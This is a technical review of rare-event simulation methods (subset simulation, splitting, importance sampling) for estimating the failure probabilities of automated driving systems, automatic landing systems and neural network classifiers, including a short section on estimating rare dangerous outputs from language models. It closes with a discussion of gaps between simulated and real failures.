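| Worst injury | Mean of 36 runs | Standard deviation between runs | Monte Carlo reference | Mean divided by reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or worse | 21 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 |
| Critical or worse | 22 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 |

The estimates were three to four times too high, but the standard deviation between runs was only about an eighth of the mean. In both rows, the reference value was about six standard deviations below the mean. A tester without a reference value would have seen 36 runs in close agreement and had no reason to doubt the estimates.

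An estimate that is too high is safer than one too low, but it can still lead to the wrong decision. If the limit for serious injury were 10⁻⁵, this cruise control would meet it according to the reference, but the estimate from subset simulation would be twice the limit.

Gyllenhammar and colleagues stress that a run took about 96,000 simulations on average, about 2,000 times fewer than the reference. This overstates the reduction, because the reference is also much more precise than a single run. To match the scatter of one run, crude Monte Carlo would need at most 11 million simulations for serious injuries and 120 million for critical ones. A run therefore needs at most 110 times fewer simulations for serious injuries and 1,200 times fewer for critical ones, before allowing for the bias.

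### Where the excess might come from

The researchers suggest that the injury curves may be responsible. These curves are S-shaped and may be unreliable at both ends. Subset simulation produces many very fast crashes, which fall at the top end, while the reference has almost none.

This explains little of the gap between the two estimates. Both methods use the same curves, so an error in a curve would change both results. None of the reference's 193 million simulations reached the impact speed at which a critical injury is 40% likely, so at 95% confidence, crashes that fast have a probability below 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. Even if every one caused a critical injury, they would account for only about 1% of the gap. Slow crashes are common enough for random simulation to measure them well.

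Random error in the reference doesn't explain the difference either. Its simulations contain the equivalent of about 1,270 serious injuries and 100 critical ones, so its random error is no more than 3% for serious injuries and 10% for critical ones.

The weights could explain part of the excess. The paper's formula for them assumes that the same share of tests carries over from each level to the next, but the trial used 5% at the first level and 10% afterwards. The researchers do not say whether they adjusted the weights. If they used 10% throughout, every level after the first got twice the correct weight. This would have roughly doubled both estimates, because nearly all crashes occur in those levels. With the correct weights, the estimates would still be 1.6 and 2.1 times too high.

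That is only a conjecture, and it does not explain the whole excess. Small errors in each level can multiply: five factors that are each 10% too high give a product 1.6 times the true value. But with 10,000 tests per level, the bias of subset simulation is usually much smaller. Åsljung and colleagues came fairly close to their own reference on similar cut-ins, so the method does not generally overestimate on such problems. Comparing, for example, how often each method produced a crash above 15 m/s would show whether the error lies in the search or in the injury calculation. The paper compares only the circumstances of the crashes, which match well.

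Several simplifications bias the injury estimates, but they affect both methods equally and so cannot cause the gap. The simulation treats every collision as head-on, the angle with the lowest injury curves, which makes injuries look rarer. It also uses the difference in speed as the impact speed and ignores how the cars crumple, which makes injuries look more common.

The search revealed a fault in the traffic model, which doesn't require a cut-in to begin in the next lane. In the later levels, many of the other cars started almost directly in front of the car under test. Random simulation also produces such cases, but they matter more for the most severe crashes, so the estimate for critical injuries may depend partly on these unrealistic starting positions.

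The trial covers one manoeuvre and one fault. Sensing is perfect within 30 metres, with no fog, glare or missed detections, and the software has no learned component. The trial shows that subset simulation can reach severe crashes in a 15-dimensional traffic model with few simulations, and that the resulting estimate can be consistently wrong.

### Lane changes and cut-outs

Some years earlier, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2018) had used the method to evaluate automated vehicles in lane changes, in *Accelerated Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in the Lane Change Scenario*. Like most such work, their evaluation covered only collisions, not injuries.

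Cut-ins and lane changes are common enough for a fleet of instrumented cars to record thousands of them. *Reliability Assessment of Complex Vehicle Scenarios with Subset Simulation* (Sharp, 2020), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, covers situations with less data. One is the motorway cut-out, a scenario from the European car-safety programme Euro NCAP, in which the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals another vehicle in front of it.

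Sharp describes each of two scenarios with a set of parameters and fits a distribution to each parameter, using driving data where available and expert assumptions otherwise. A Bayesian network links the parameters, and subset simulation draws test cases from it to estimate the driving software's probability of failure.

The failing tests also help show which parameters matter. A parameter has a strong influence on failure if its distribution among the failures is very different from its original one, and probably matters little if the two are the same. Sharp calculates a sensitivity index for each parameter from the failures and uses it to decide which assumptions most need better data. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, since a poor guess about an unimportant parameter does little harm.

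The index can also hide a wrong assumption. If an expert assumes that the exposed vehicle always moves at 60 km/h or more, its speed may have little effect on the result. Judging by the index, collecting data on speed will then seem unnecessary, even though a stationary vehicle would have caused most of the failures. Sharp acknowledges that the quality of the assumptions limits the results. A Monte Carlo reference would not solve this, because it would use the same assumptions.

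### Automatic landing

Aviation rules suit this kind of estimate better than road traffic rules because they already set limits as probabilities. They also list the conditions to cover. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), part of the European aviation regulator's rules for landing in poor visibility, requires the developer of an automatic landing system to account for flap settings, centre of gravity, landing weight, wind, turbulence, wind shear, the landing guidance signal and the system's tolerances. This list is close to an ODD characterisation, and the developer must state any limits on these variables.

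In *Failure Probability Analysis of an Automatic Landing System* (2016), Mumm, Löbl and Holzapfel tested a landing system for a small aircraft. Their simulation includes the aircraft, its actuators and sensors, and the flight controller, which is conventional software. Its fourteen random inputs cover the mean wind, the turbulence, the position, width and strength of two gusts near the start of the runway, the extra lift close to the ground, and an error of up to one foot in the radar altimeter, which triggers the final levelling out.

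A safe landing has to stay within seven limits. For example, the aircraft must touch down between 60 and 400 metres along the runway, within 8 metres of the centre line, and with a sink rate of no more than 2 m/s. The researchers required the probability of breaking each limit to be below 10⁻⁶. Each limit needs its own run of subset simulation, because a landing that comes close to one limit may be far from another.

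The paper gives results for two of the limits, both set at 5°. One is on the crab angle, the angle between the aircraft's nose and the runway, which damages the landing gear if it is too large at touchdown. The other is on the bank angle, the sideways tilt of the wings. No run produced a failure, so the researchers used the probability curve from subset simulation to find the angle that the aircraft exceeds with a probability of 10⁻⁶. This was 2.5° for the crab angle and 3.6° for the bank angle. Both are below 5°, so the system meets both limits in the simulated conditions.

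With 500 tests per round and six rounds after the first, each run took about 3,200 simulated landings. The researchers put the coefficient of variation at about 35%, which is probably too low. The variance formula gives 33% for independent tests but 54% with a chain-correlation factor of 2, the value used in the worked example with fog and glare. The crab angle has enough margin that the difference does not matter.

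The wind matters far more. Mumm and colleagues took its distribution from the European rules but cut it off at 5 knots in each direction. In the distribution they give, the crosswind has a standard deviation of about 13 knots, so the cut-off excludes roughly 70% of crosswinds. Crosswind is the main cause of a crab angle. The probability of 10⁻⁶ therefore applies to landings in light wind, and the researchers say that they still need to study stronger winds. They also had no Monte Carlo reference. At that probability, a Monte Carlo estimate with an error of 35% would have taken about eight million simulated landings.

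The same institute later applied the method to the automatic landing system of its research aircraft, a Diamond DA42. In *Efficient Estimation of Probability of Exceeding Performance Limits for Automatic Landing Systems*, Mishra, Schwaiger and colleagues (2022) combined a flight model with the guidance and control algorithms, the navigation system and sensor models. They estimated the probability of breaking the limits in the European rules, where the permitted probabilities are between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁸.

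In *Efficient verification and validation of performance-based safety requirements using subset simulation* (2021), Mishra, Schwaiger and colleagues had already used these tools on an instrument that measures an aircraft's attitude and heading, and on the hovering of an electric aircraft. As in Sharp's thesis, they used the simulated tests to find which parameters most influenced failure.

These systems consist of flight models, control algorithms and sensors. *Subset Simulation Based Operational Risk Assessment of Procedures for Go-Around Handling* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2024), however, assesses a new procedure for air traffic controllers in which a machine-learning model predicts go-arounds. In a go-around, the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away, which may bring the aircraft too close to other traffic. The paper estimates the risk that aircraft lose their required separation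 or set off a traffic alarm. This estimate covers the whole procedure, and the model's errors are one of several factors in it.

### A highway autopilot with learned vision

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) reports the trial that comes closest to the obstacle detector. It tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's open-source driver-assistance system for highways, which owners had installed in more than 4,500 cars at the time. In OpenPilot, one neural network estimates how the camera is moving and another detects the lane and the vehicles ahead. A conventional planner then calculates a path from their outputs.

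The researchers connected OpenPilot to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each simulation lasts up to ten seconds on the same kilometre of highway, with five other cars. A test has 426 random numbers, of which four describe the weather and 18 describe the starting positions and speeds of the six cars. The other 404 are weights in a neural network that drives the five other cars. Earlier researchers had trained this network to imitate human drivers, so part of the operational profile is learned.

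The score is the shortest time to collision during the simulation. Any score below 0.1 seconds counts as a failure, so failures include a few extremely close misses. The researchers call their method adaptive multilevel splitting, but it works much like subset simulation because it uses MCMC to change the conditions of finished tests instead of restarting them partway.

The reference estimate comes from about 160,000 random simulations, of which roughly one in 10,000 failed. The paper reports this as one failure per 1,250 miles, which is about the distance covered by 10,000 ten-second simulations at 20 m/s. Only about 16 simulations failed, so the estimated rate is uncertain by about 25%.

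Splitting reduced the variance of the estimate for failures this rare by up to a factor of ten compared with the same number of random simulations. Random simulation was more efficient for less extreme events, with a time to collision above 0.8 seconds and a probability above about one in 1,000.

The researchers then trained a normalizing flow on the failures that splitting had found, and used it for importance sampling. This reduced the variance by a factor of about 100, counting the simulations that splitting had already used. Unlike the later truck trial, this one used its failures to calculate a probability. But the flow learns only from failures that splitting has found. A kind of failure that makes up a tenth of the total would appear only once or twice in the reference, so the comparison could easily fail to show that splitting had missed it.

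The rate of one in 1,250 miles also depends heavily on the weather, which the researchers chose without using weather records. In their distribution, rain falls in about 42% of simulations, far more often than on most highways, and rain was one of the two main conditions in which OpenPilot failed. The sun's height is equally likely to be anywhere between the horizon and directly overhead, so no simulation takes place at night. The simulator also had no radar model, although most cars with OpenPilot use radar to help detect vehicles. Norden and colleagues accept that a car with radar might have avoided some of the crashes.

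There was little real-world evidence to compare with the simulated results. In 2018, Comma AI claimed that drivers had to take over about once an hour, or every 45 miles at the simulated speed. That is 28 times as often as the simulated failures. But drivers take over for many reasons, and manufacturers have no common standard for when drivers should do so.

The failures are more informative than the failure rate. They form four clusters, one for each combination of direct sun or rain with a low or high closing speed. At low closing speeds the cars mostly scraped each other, and at high ones they collided hard. In one crash in the rain, the system misjudged the edges of the lane.

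In one crash in direct sun, the vision system lost track of the car ahead and correctly reported high uncertainty about that car's position. The planner made too little allowance for this uncertainty and relied on the average estimated position, which had shifted well forward, so it accelerated into the car. Testing the vision system alone would have shown that it lost track of a vehicle but would not have revealed the crash, and testing the planner with accurate positions would have shown no fault.

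## Trials on neural networks

Most experiments that apply subset simulation and related methods to neural networks test the network alone, not as part of a car or aircraft. Researchers make small random changes to the pixels of one image and estimate how often the network's answer changes. Testing each changed image can take far less than a millisecond, so researchers can run millions of tests, compared with thousands in a driving simulator.

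### Random changes to a single input

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses adaptive multilevel splitting to estimate how often random changes to an image make a classifier fail. Each pixel may change independently by up to ε, with all amounts equally likely. The score is the classifier's margin, and a failure is any answer that differs from the network's answer for the original image. The algorithm starts with 10,000 changed images and keeps the 10% closest to failure. It copies these at random until there are 10,000 again, then moves each copy through 1,000 small steps. As in the OpenPilot trial, this version of splitting works much like subset simulation.

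For some networks, none of the allowed changes can cause a failure, so the thresholds would approach zero forever. The algorithm therefore returns zero once its running estimate falls below a preset minimum.

The researchers checked the results against formal verification, which proves whether any input in a region violates a property. They used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide, and 500 properties, of which 172 can be violated and 328 cannot. Splitting found a violation for all 172 and returned a violation probability of zero for all 328. Crude Monte Carlo with ten billion samples per property missed eight of the 172, so each of those eight probably has a violation probability below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A typical splitting run took 3 seconds, and a crude Monte Carlo run took 3 minutes.

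The 172 properties test the method better than the other 328, which a method that always returned zero would also get right. The estimates also agreed closely with crude Monte Carlo for probabilities above about 3 × 10⁻⁷, the range in which the researchers compared them. Formal verification is too slow for large networks, and an estimate of zero from splitting does not prove that failures are impossible, because the search could have missed a small failure region, as in the wet-road example.

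Webb and colleagues then tested the method on networks that classify handwritten digits and small colour photographs, the largest with about two million parameters. The estimates again agreed with crude Monte Carlo where failures were common enough to count, although the photographs needed longer chains than the digits.

In the last experiment, the preset minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹. This is only the level at which the algorithm stops, and no experiment could confirm an estimate near it. The researchers compared the share of 50 digits that reached this minimum with the share that another method certified as having no failures. The true share of failure-free digits lies between the two. The share from splitting is the upper limit even if splitting misses failures, because it then counts vulnerable digits as safe. The certification method ran out of memory for the larger values of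 ε, while splitting did not.

Long chains make the samples nearly independent but require many runs of the network. With 10,000 images and 1,000 steps, each round after the first takes up to ten million runs. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, splitting needs about 40 million runs in total, whereas crude Monte Carlo would need about 22 million for the same error. At 10⁻¹⁰, splitting needs about 90 million and crude Monte Carlo about a trillion. These settings therefore don't reduce the number of runs at the failure probability assumed for the obstacle detector. At ten seconds per test, 40 million tests would take more than 12 years on one machine.

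Later work tried to reduce the number of runs. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) uses a hypothesis test, which counts the network as locally robust if its estimated failure probability is below a critical level. Such a test can need fewer runs than a full estimate because it doesn't have to determine how far below that level the probability is. The paper's theoretical guarantees hold for a finite number of samples, not only as the number approaches infinity.

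The same researchers then published *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023), which uses the network's gradients. These show how each pixel affects the score. Deep-learning software calculates them automatically, so ignoring them wastes information.

### Failures of an explanation

*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) applies subset simulation to the maps that explainability methods produce to show which pixels influenced a network's answer. Engineers who use such maps to look for bias, as Cappi and colleagues do with runway images, need them to be stable. The study considers two failures. In one, a small change to the image leaves the answer the same but gives a very different map. In the other, the answer changes but the map stays much the same, so the map gives no sign that anything is wrong.

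The second failure requires two conditions together, and the search scores them in stages. The first thresholds use the classifier's margin until the answer changes. Later thresholds use the similarity between the new map and the original, and the search keeps only images with a changed answer. A tester could use the same approach for any failure that combines two conditions, if the first is itself rare.

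The table shows four of the six results, converted from logarithms. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs, and CelebA is a set of faces. The researchers calculated the crude Monte Carlo figures from a formula instead of running the samples.

| Images | Failure | Probability | Samples reported for subset simulation | Approximate runs including chain steps | Crude Monte Carlo for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
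| Digits | Same answer, different map | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 15,000 | 3 million | 11 million |
| Digits | Different answer, same map | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 27,500 | 6 million | 1.3 × 10¹² |
| CIFAR-10 | Different answer, same map | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 40,000 | 9 million | 7 × 10¹⁵ |
| CelebA | Different answer, same map | 2 × 10⁻³¹ | 80,000 | 18 million | 5 × 10³¹ |

The estimates in the fifth column are not from the paper. The reported sample counts are roughly consistent with 2,500 samples per round, so they appear to leave out the 250 chain steps used to generate each new sample. Each step requires running both the network and the explainability method. Counting these steps reduces the saving in the first row from a factor of 750 to about four, but the saving is still very large for the rarer failures.

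Huang and colleagues checked the accuracy of subset simulation against crude Monte Carlo with 100 million random changes to one digit, and found close agreement down to probabilities of about 2 to 4 × 10⁻⁸. At that level crude Monte Carlo finds only two to four failures, so its estimate is also very rough. The subset simulation estimate of 2 × 10⁻³¹ has not been checked.

### Why one image is not an operational design domain

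The failure probability around one image applies to one scene and one kind of noise, which may be nothing like a change in driving conditions. In the study of explanations, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image changes independently by up to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightening the whole picture by 0.01 is well within that limit, but independent changes nearly cancel out on average, so the probability that they brighten the picture by that much is below 10⁻²⁰⁰. On a road, the same brightening happens whenever a cloud moves off the sun. A network can therefore have an extremely small failure probability under pixel noise and still fail often in slightly different light.

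The usual definition also does not depend on whether the original answer was correct. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) defines the local measure as the probability that the answer for a changed input differs from the answer for the original. If an obstacle detector misses a pedestrian in the original image and in every changed version of it, this probability is zero.

To get a failure probability for the whole ODD, the tester has to compare the outputs with the correct answers and average the local failure probabilities over scenes, weighted by the operational profile. Suppose pixel noise almost never changes a detector's output, but the detector gets one scene in 100,000 wrong with or without noise. The average is then 10⁻⁵, however small the local probabilities are in the other scenes.

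### Adding up the cells

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend the cell-based model of Zhao, Huang and colleagues. They divide the input space into small cells and calculate

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability that an input in use falls in cell i, λᵢ is the probability of misclassification within that cell, and λ is the probability of misclassification for a random input. The calculation has four steps.

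1. Find the smallest distance between two examples with different correct labels, and make the cells smaller than that. Each cell should then have only one correct label.
2. Estimate Opᵢ by smoothing the collected data into a continuous distribution.
3. Estimate λᵢ by testing random points in the cell, or by splitting if failures are rare.
4. Multiply the two for each cell, add up the results and calculate the uncertainty.

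If a cell still contains examples with different labels after the first step, the model counts every network output there as a failure. Cells without examples have no labels, so the network's most common answer in each of them counts as correct.

The model needs several assumptions:

- The collected data follow the operational profile.
- The distance between classes can be estimated from those data.
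- Within a cell, all inputs are equally likely and share one correct label.
- In every cell, the network does better than random guessing.
- The errors in the estimates for different cells are independent.

Dong and colleagues discuss how to relax these assumptions and admit that independence is hard to justify. They also note that developers often collect equal amounts of data for every class, which violates the first assumption.

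In the first trial, the network's task was to separate points in a square, each given by two numbers, into two classes.

| Data | Cells | Error on test points | Average over cells, unweighted | Estimate weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

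In the main example, weighting raises the estimate by almost two thirds because the network makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where much of the data lies. The model should capture this effect.

The model's estimate of λ is nearly four times lower than the test error rate in the main example and almost ten times lower with sparse data. Yet the test error rate is an unbiased estimate of λ if the test points follow the operational profile. The researchers interpret the lower estimates as evidence that the networks are robust. A more worrying explanation is that when a network is always wrong in an empty cell, its wrong answer counts as correct and the cell adds nothing to the estimate. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which would explain why the gap is largest in that case.

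The paper's upper bounds do not reach the test error. For the main example, the bound at 97.5% confidence is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The paper's formula and stated variance give a bound of about 0.9%, which is still only half the test error. The reported bound is therefore too low, unless the figure labelled as a variance is really a standard deviation.

Images have too many cells for this calculation. Even with two cells per pixel, a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit has about 10²³⁶ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore use a neural network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers and estimate the profile in that smaller space. They then pick some of the collected images at random, use the splitting method of Webb and colleagues to estimate the failure probability around each one, and average the results, weighted by the profile.

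As described, this procedure counts the profile twice. The collected images are assumed to follow the profile already, so common conditions supply more images, and each of those images also gets a higher weight. Suppose 90% of an underwater robot's images show clear water, 10% show murky water, and both kinds fill equally large regions of the compressed space. Murky water should then make up 10% of the weighted average but makes up only about 1.2%. If the robot fails mainly in murky water, the estimate is about eight times too low. The weighting would be correct if the images were spread evenly over the compressed space.

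The first case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment in a tank. Its detector must recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the cage where the vehicle docks. The researchers used a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, to trace how a misclassification could lead the vehicle too close to an object. They left out images with more than one object to simplify the reliability estimate. The profile was fairly flat, so weighting changed little.

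The researchers compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. They tested both on an underwater detector and on a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training made the underwater detector more reliable by their measure, but it reduced the average precision of the wheeled robot's detector from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that such a large loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness.

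In both cases the estimates stabilized as the number of sampled images grew. This shows that the sampling error had become small, but the estimates could still be biased. The account of the trials doesn't include an observed rate of mistakes on later missions to compare with the estimates.

### Runway detection during an approach

The study by Moss and colleagues is closer to the obstacle detector case because it varies physical conditions instead of pixels. A neural network detects the runway in images from a flight simulator, and a failure is a missed runway. The two conditions are the approach angle, which is normally distributed around 3° with a standard deviation of 0.5°, and the distance to the runway, which runs up to 4 nautical miles, with short distances the most likely.

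Each test gives only a pass or a fail, so ordinary subset simulation would have no score to guide its search. Moss and colleagues instead fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an outcome and the uncertainty of that prediction. In each round, they run the detector under three new combinations of conditions: one where the prediction is most uncertain, one near the predicted edge of the failure region, and one inside that region. At the end, they use the model to predict a pass or a fail for each point on a 500 by 500 grid, then add up the predicted failures using weights from the operational profile.

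After 999 tests, 571 of which were failures, the estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³. The estimate had settled after just over 400 tests. Random testing would have produced only about six failures in 999 tests.

On three invented problems with known answers, the method's error was below 1%. The runway detector's true failure probability is not known, but it is high enough to measure directly. About 17,000 random tests would have given it to within 10% and shown whether the model had missed a failure region. The method as it stands is also hard to extend to more conditions. The researchers suggest adding roll angle, weather, time of day and other airports, but a grid with 500 values for each of five conditions has about 3 × 10¹³ points, so they would need another way to add up the failures.

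In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) use the same algorithm in a complete argument for certifying vision-based landing. Their hazard analysis limits the runway detector's failure probability to 10⁻⁴ per approach. They deliberately stopped the algorithm after 33 rounds, or about 99 tests, to show what a developer should do with a detector that does not meet its limit. The estimated failure probability was 58 times the limit.

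One remedy they suggest is to use the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, which they say would bring the probability of missing the runway below 10⁻⁴. This is a sensible way to narrow an ODD, but 99 tests are weak evidence for such a low figure. Each test also uses a single image, while the limit applies to a whole approach, during which the camera takes many images. The probability of missing the runway in at least one of them could be much higher than the probability for a single image, and the probability of missing it in all of them could be much lower.

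The estimate is again 5.8 × 10⁻³, but this does not confirm the earlier result. Durand and colleagues assume a wider spread of distances, which raises the share of tests beyond 2 nautical miles from about 4.5% to 18%. If nearly all failures occur beyond that distance, as their proposed remedy implies, the estimate should have changed, unless their narrower spread of approach angles cancelled the effect.

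None of these studies combines a probability distribution over a full ODD, a learned component, subset simulation and a check against real operation. *SCARCE* does not either, because its main test also uses random changes to individual digits. The OpenPilot trial by Norden and colleagues, included in the table, comes closest to combining all four among the driving trials.

| Study | Distribution of conditions | Method | Check against reality |
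|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | Noise around one input | Splitting, close to subset simulation | None |
| Huang and colleagues | Noise around one image | Subset simulation | None |
| Dong and colleagues | Estimated from collected images | Splitting around each sampled image | A real robot, but no observed failure rate |
| Norden and colleagues | Weather and traffic, partly assumed | Splitting, close to subset simulation | A rough figure for how often drivers took over |
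| Moss and colleagues | Two assumed conditions | Surrogate and importance sampling | Flight tests proposed |
| Durand and colleagues | Two assumed conditions | Surrogate and importance sampling | Flight tests proposed |

### Rare outputs of language models

A language model draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer a million times and then a dangerous one. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (September 2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues estimate how often one fixed prompt produces a dangerous answer.

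The proposal distribution for importance sampling is a copy of the model with slightly altered weights. Training makes the copy more likely to produce the rare event. To prevent a few outputs from dominating the estimate, the algorithm monitors the effective sample size during training and adjusts how strongly it keeps the copy close to the original.

The researchers tested the method on more than 300 events, with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹, in two small models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They had independent reference values for all the events. For one family of events, in which the output contains particular tokens, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as crude Monte Carlo at probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, even counting the computation for training. After training, 128 outputs from the smaller model were enough for a rough estimate. For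 events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, an average of 95% of the estimates for each event were within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

This probability comes from the model's own sampling, not from outside conditions. A probability comparable to the obstacle detector's would also need a distribution over the prompts people send, in place of the operational profile.

Yang and colleagues also compared their method with one that uses score-guided MCMC to make small changes to finished outputs, much as subset simulation does with test conditions. The comparison method worked for moderately rare events but found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. They attribute this to the small changes, which make it hard to reach isolated groups of outputs.

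## What simulated failures say about real ones

Suppose a tester runs subset simulation on the obstacle detector and estimates that it misses one obstacle in a million. This estimate depends on the operational profile, the simulator, the rule for what counts as a miss and the exact version of the detector. If any of these differs on the road, the real failure probability may differ too, however carefully the tester ran the algorithm.

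The probability of a miss depends on the rule for what counts as one, which is easy to forget. In the simulated test, the detector passes if it reports the obstacle in at least one of 20 frames. If the car's braking software waits for three detections in a row, some of those passes would not make the car brake, and the probability of a miss is higher under that stricter rule. The rule can also change by accident between simulator and road. A simulator stores the position of every obstacle, but a person has to mark the obstacles in real footage. If the labeller overlooks a grey coat in fog, the detector's failure to report it will not count as a miss.

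### When conditions are more common than assumed

If the profile is wrong, the tester can often correct the estimate without running new tests. Let π be the profile used in the run, π′ the one that holds on the road, and p and p′ the corresponding failure probabilities. Multiplying and dividing by π gives

p′ = ∫ I(x) π′(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [π′(x)/π(x)] π(x) dx

The failing tests in the final round follow π restricted to the failure region, which has density I(x)π(x)/p. The integral is therefore p times the average density ratio over the N_F failing tests:

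p′ ≈ p × (1/N_F) Σ π′(xᵢ)/π(xᵢ)

Suppose fog makes up 5% of driving in the profile but 10% on the road, and 60% of the failing tests were in fog. Each failure in fog gets a weight of 10/5 = 2, and every other failure gets a weight of 90/95 ≈ 0.947. The average weight is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.947 ≈ 1.58, so the failure probability rises from 10⁻⁶ to 1.58 × 10⁻⁶. This assumes that fog is more frequent on the road than in the profile, but no thicker.

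If the ratio never exceeds some number M, then p′ ≤ M p. In the fog example M is 2, so doubling the fog can at most double the failure probability, wherever the failures are. This bound is useful when nobody knows the true profile but experts can say how far the assumed profile might be from it. But the experts have to consider combinations of conditions. If fog, low sun and heavy rain are independent and each is twice as common as assumed, all three occur together eight times as often as assumed.

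Neither formula helps with conditions that the run never sampled. If the profile contains no snow, π is zero there, the ratio is infinite and the run has no failures in snow to reweight. A similar problem arises when the profile makes a condition far too rare. Suppose one in 10,000 of the detector's failures under the profile involves hail. A final round with 317 failures has only about a 3% chance of including a hail failure. If hail is 10,000 times as common on the road as in the profile, the true failure probability doubles, but the reweighted estimate will most likely stay the same.

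In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide an ODD into situations, estimate a success rate for each and weight it by how often the situation occurs. They tested this on an object detector with 10,000 driving photographs labelled by weather and time of day. The detector found 65.3% of the people overall and 65.0% in clear daylight, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. With so few observations, the true rate in that fog could be from about 8% to 45%. If such fog became a hundred times as common, the overall rate would be between 60% and 64%. Only more photographs of such fog could narrow that range.

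For trucks in fog at night, the data contained a single observation, a miss. The method still gives a success rate of one third, because it starts by assuming that success and failure are equally likely. With no observations, it would give one half. It also reports an uncertainty of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is appropriately high, but an estimate this uncertain can't support a failure probability of 10⁻⁶.

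### Hidden and spurious failures

An error in the simulator is harder to correct. Imagine running every test twice, once in the simulator and once on a real road under the same conditions. A hidden failure is a test that passes in simulation but fails on the road, and a spurious failure is the reverse. If h and s are their probabilities, then

p_real = p_sim + h − s

p_sim includes spurious failures, so their probability, s, cannot exceed 10⁻⁶, and they can only make the detector look less reliable than it is. Hidden failures come from the other 99.9999% of tests, so their probability, h, could be almost as high as 1.

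Suppose the tester runs 3,000 paired tests under conditions drawn at random from the profile and finds no hidden failures. By the 3/n rule, h is below 10⁻³ at 95% confidence, so the real failure probability could be as high as about 10⁻³, a thousand times the simulated figure. Showing that h is below 10⁻⁶ takes 3 million paired tests, but 3 million real tests with no misses would be enough to show that the detector meets a limit of 10⁻⁶ without a simulator.

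Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose a formal check of whether a simulator's failure rate matches the real one. They break down the difference between the two estimates into random error in the simulated tests, random error in the real tests and the simulator's bias. More tests reduce the random errors but not the bias.

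In the paper's invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road tests (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The simulated rate must be within 2 percentage points of the real one with 95% confidence, but the data give only 83% confidence. Doubling the number of simulated tests raises this to 91%, which is still too low, but an improved simulator with a rate of 2.9% meets the requirement. A further 50,000 simulated tests then put the simulated rate between 2.69% and 2.98%. The real rate may still differ from the simulated one by up to 2 points, so it could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 5%.

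Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the check is weak for rare failures, because a small road sample usually contains none, and a simulator that wrongly shows none would pass. They also note that two similar rates can come from very different failures. If h and s are equal, p_sim is exactly right, but engineers who rely on the list of failing conditions may work on the wrong problems.

### How often simulation and reality disagree

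Researchers have measured disagreements far more frequent than one in a million. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small robot car around indoor tracks and repeated the runs in a digital twin, a simulation built to copy the car and the tracks. They tested two driving systems, a neural network that steered directly from camera images and a system that combined lidar-based obstacle detection with a separate planner and controller. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. They also tried mixed reality, in which a real car drives while software adds simulated objects to its sensor data.

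| Scenario | Driving system | Failures on the real track | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on straight sections | Camera | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on straight sections | Lidar | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | Camera | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | Lidar | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
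| Unfamiliar room | Camera | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room | Lidar | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The camera system had spurious failures in one scenario and hidden failures in another, so no single correction factor would fix the simulator. When the researchers gave the lidar system's planner the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs near the bend, both in simulation and on the track. Its hidden failures therefore came from perception, which the obstacle detector handles. Mixed reality matched the failure counts in every row, though the numbers are small. But it needs a real car to drive every run, so it cannot provide thousands of tests in rare conditions.

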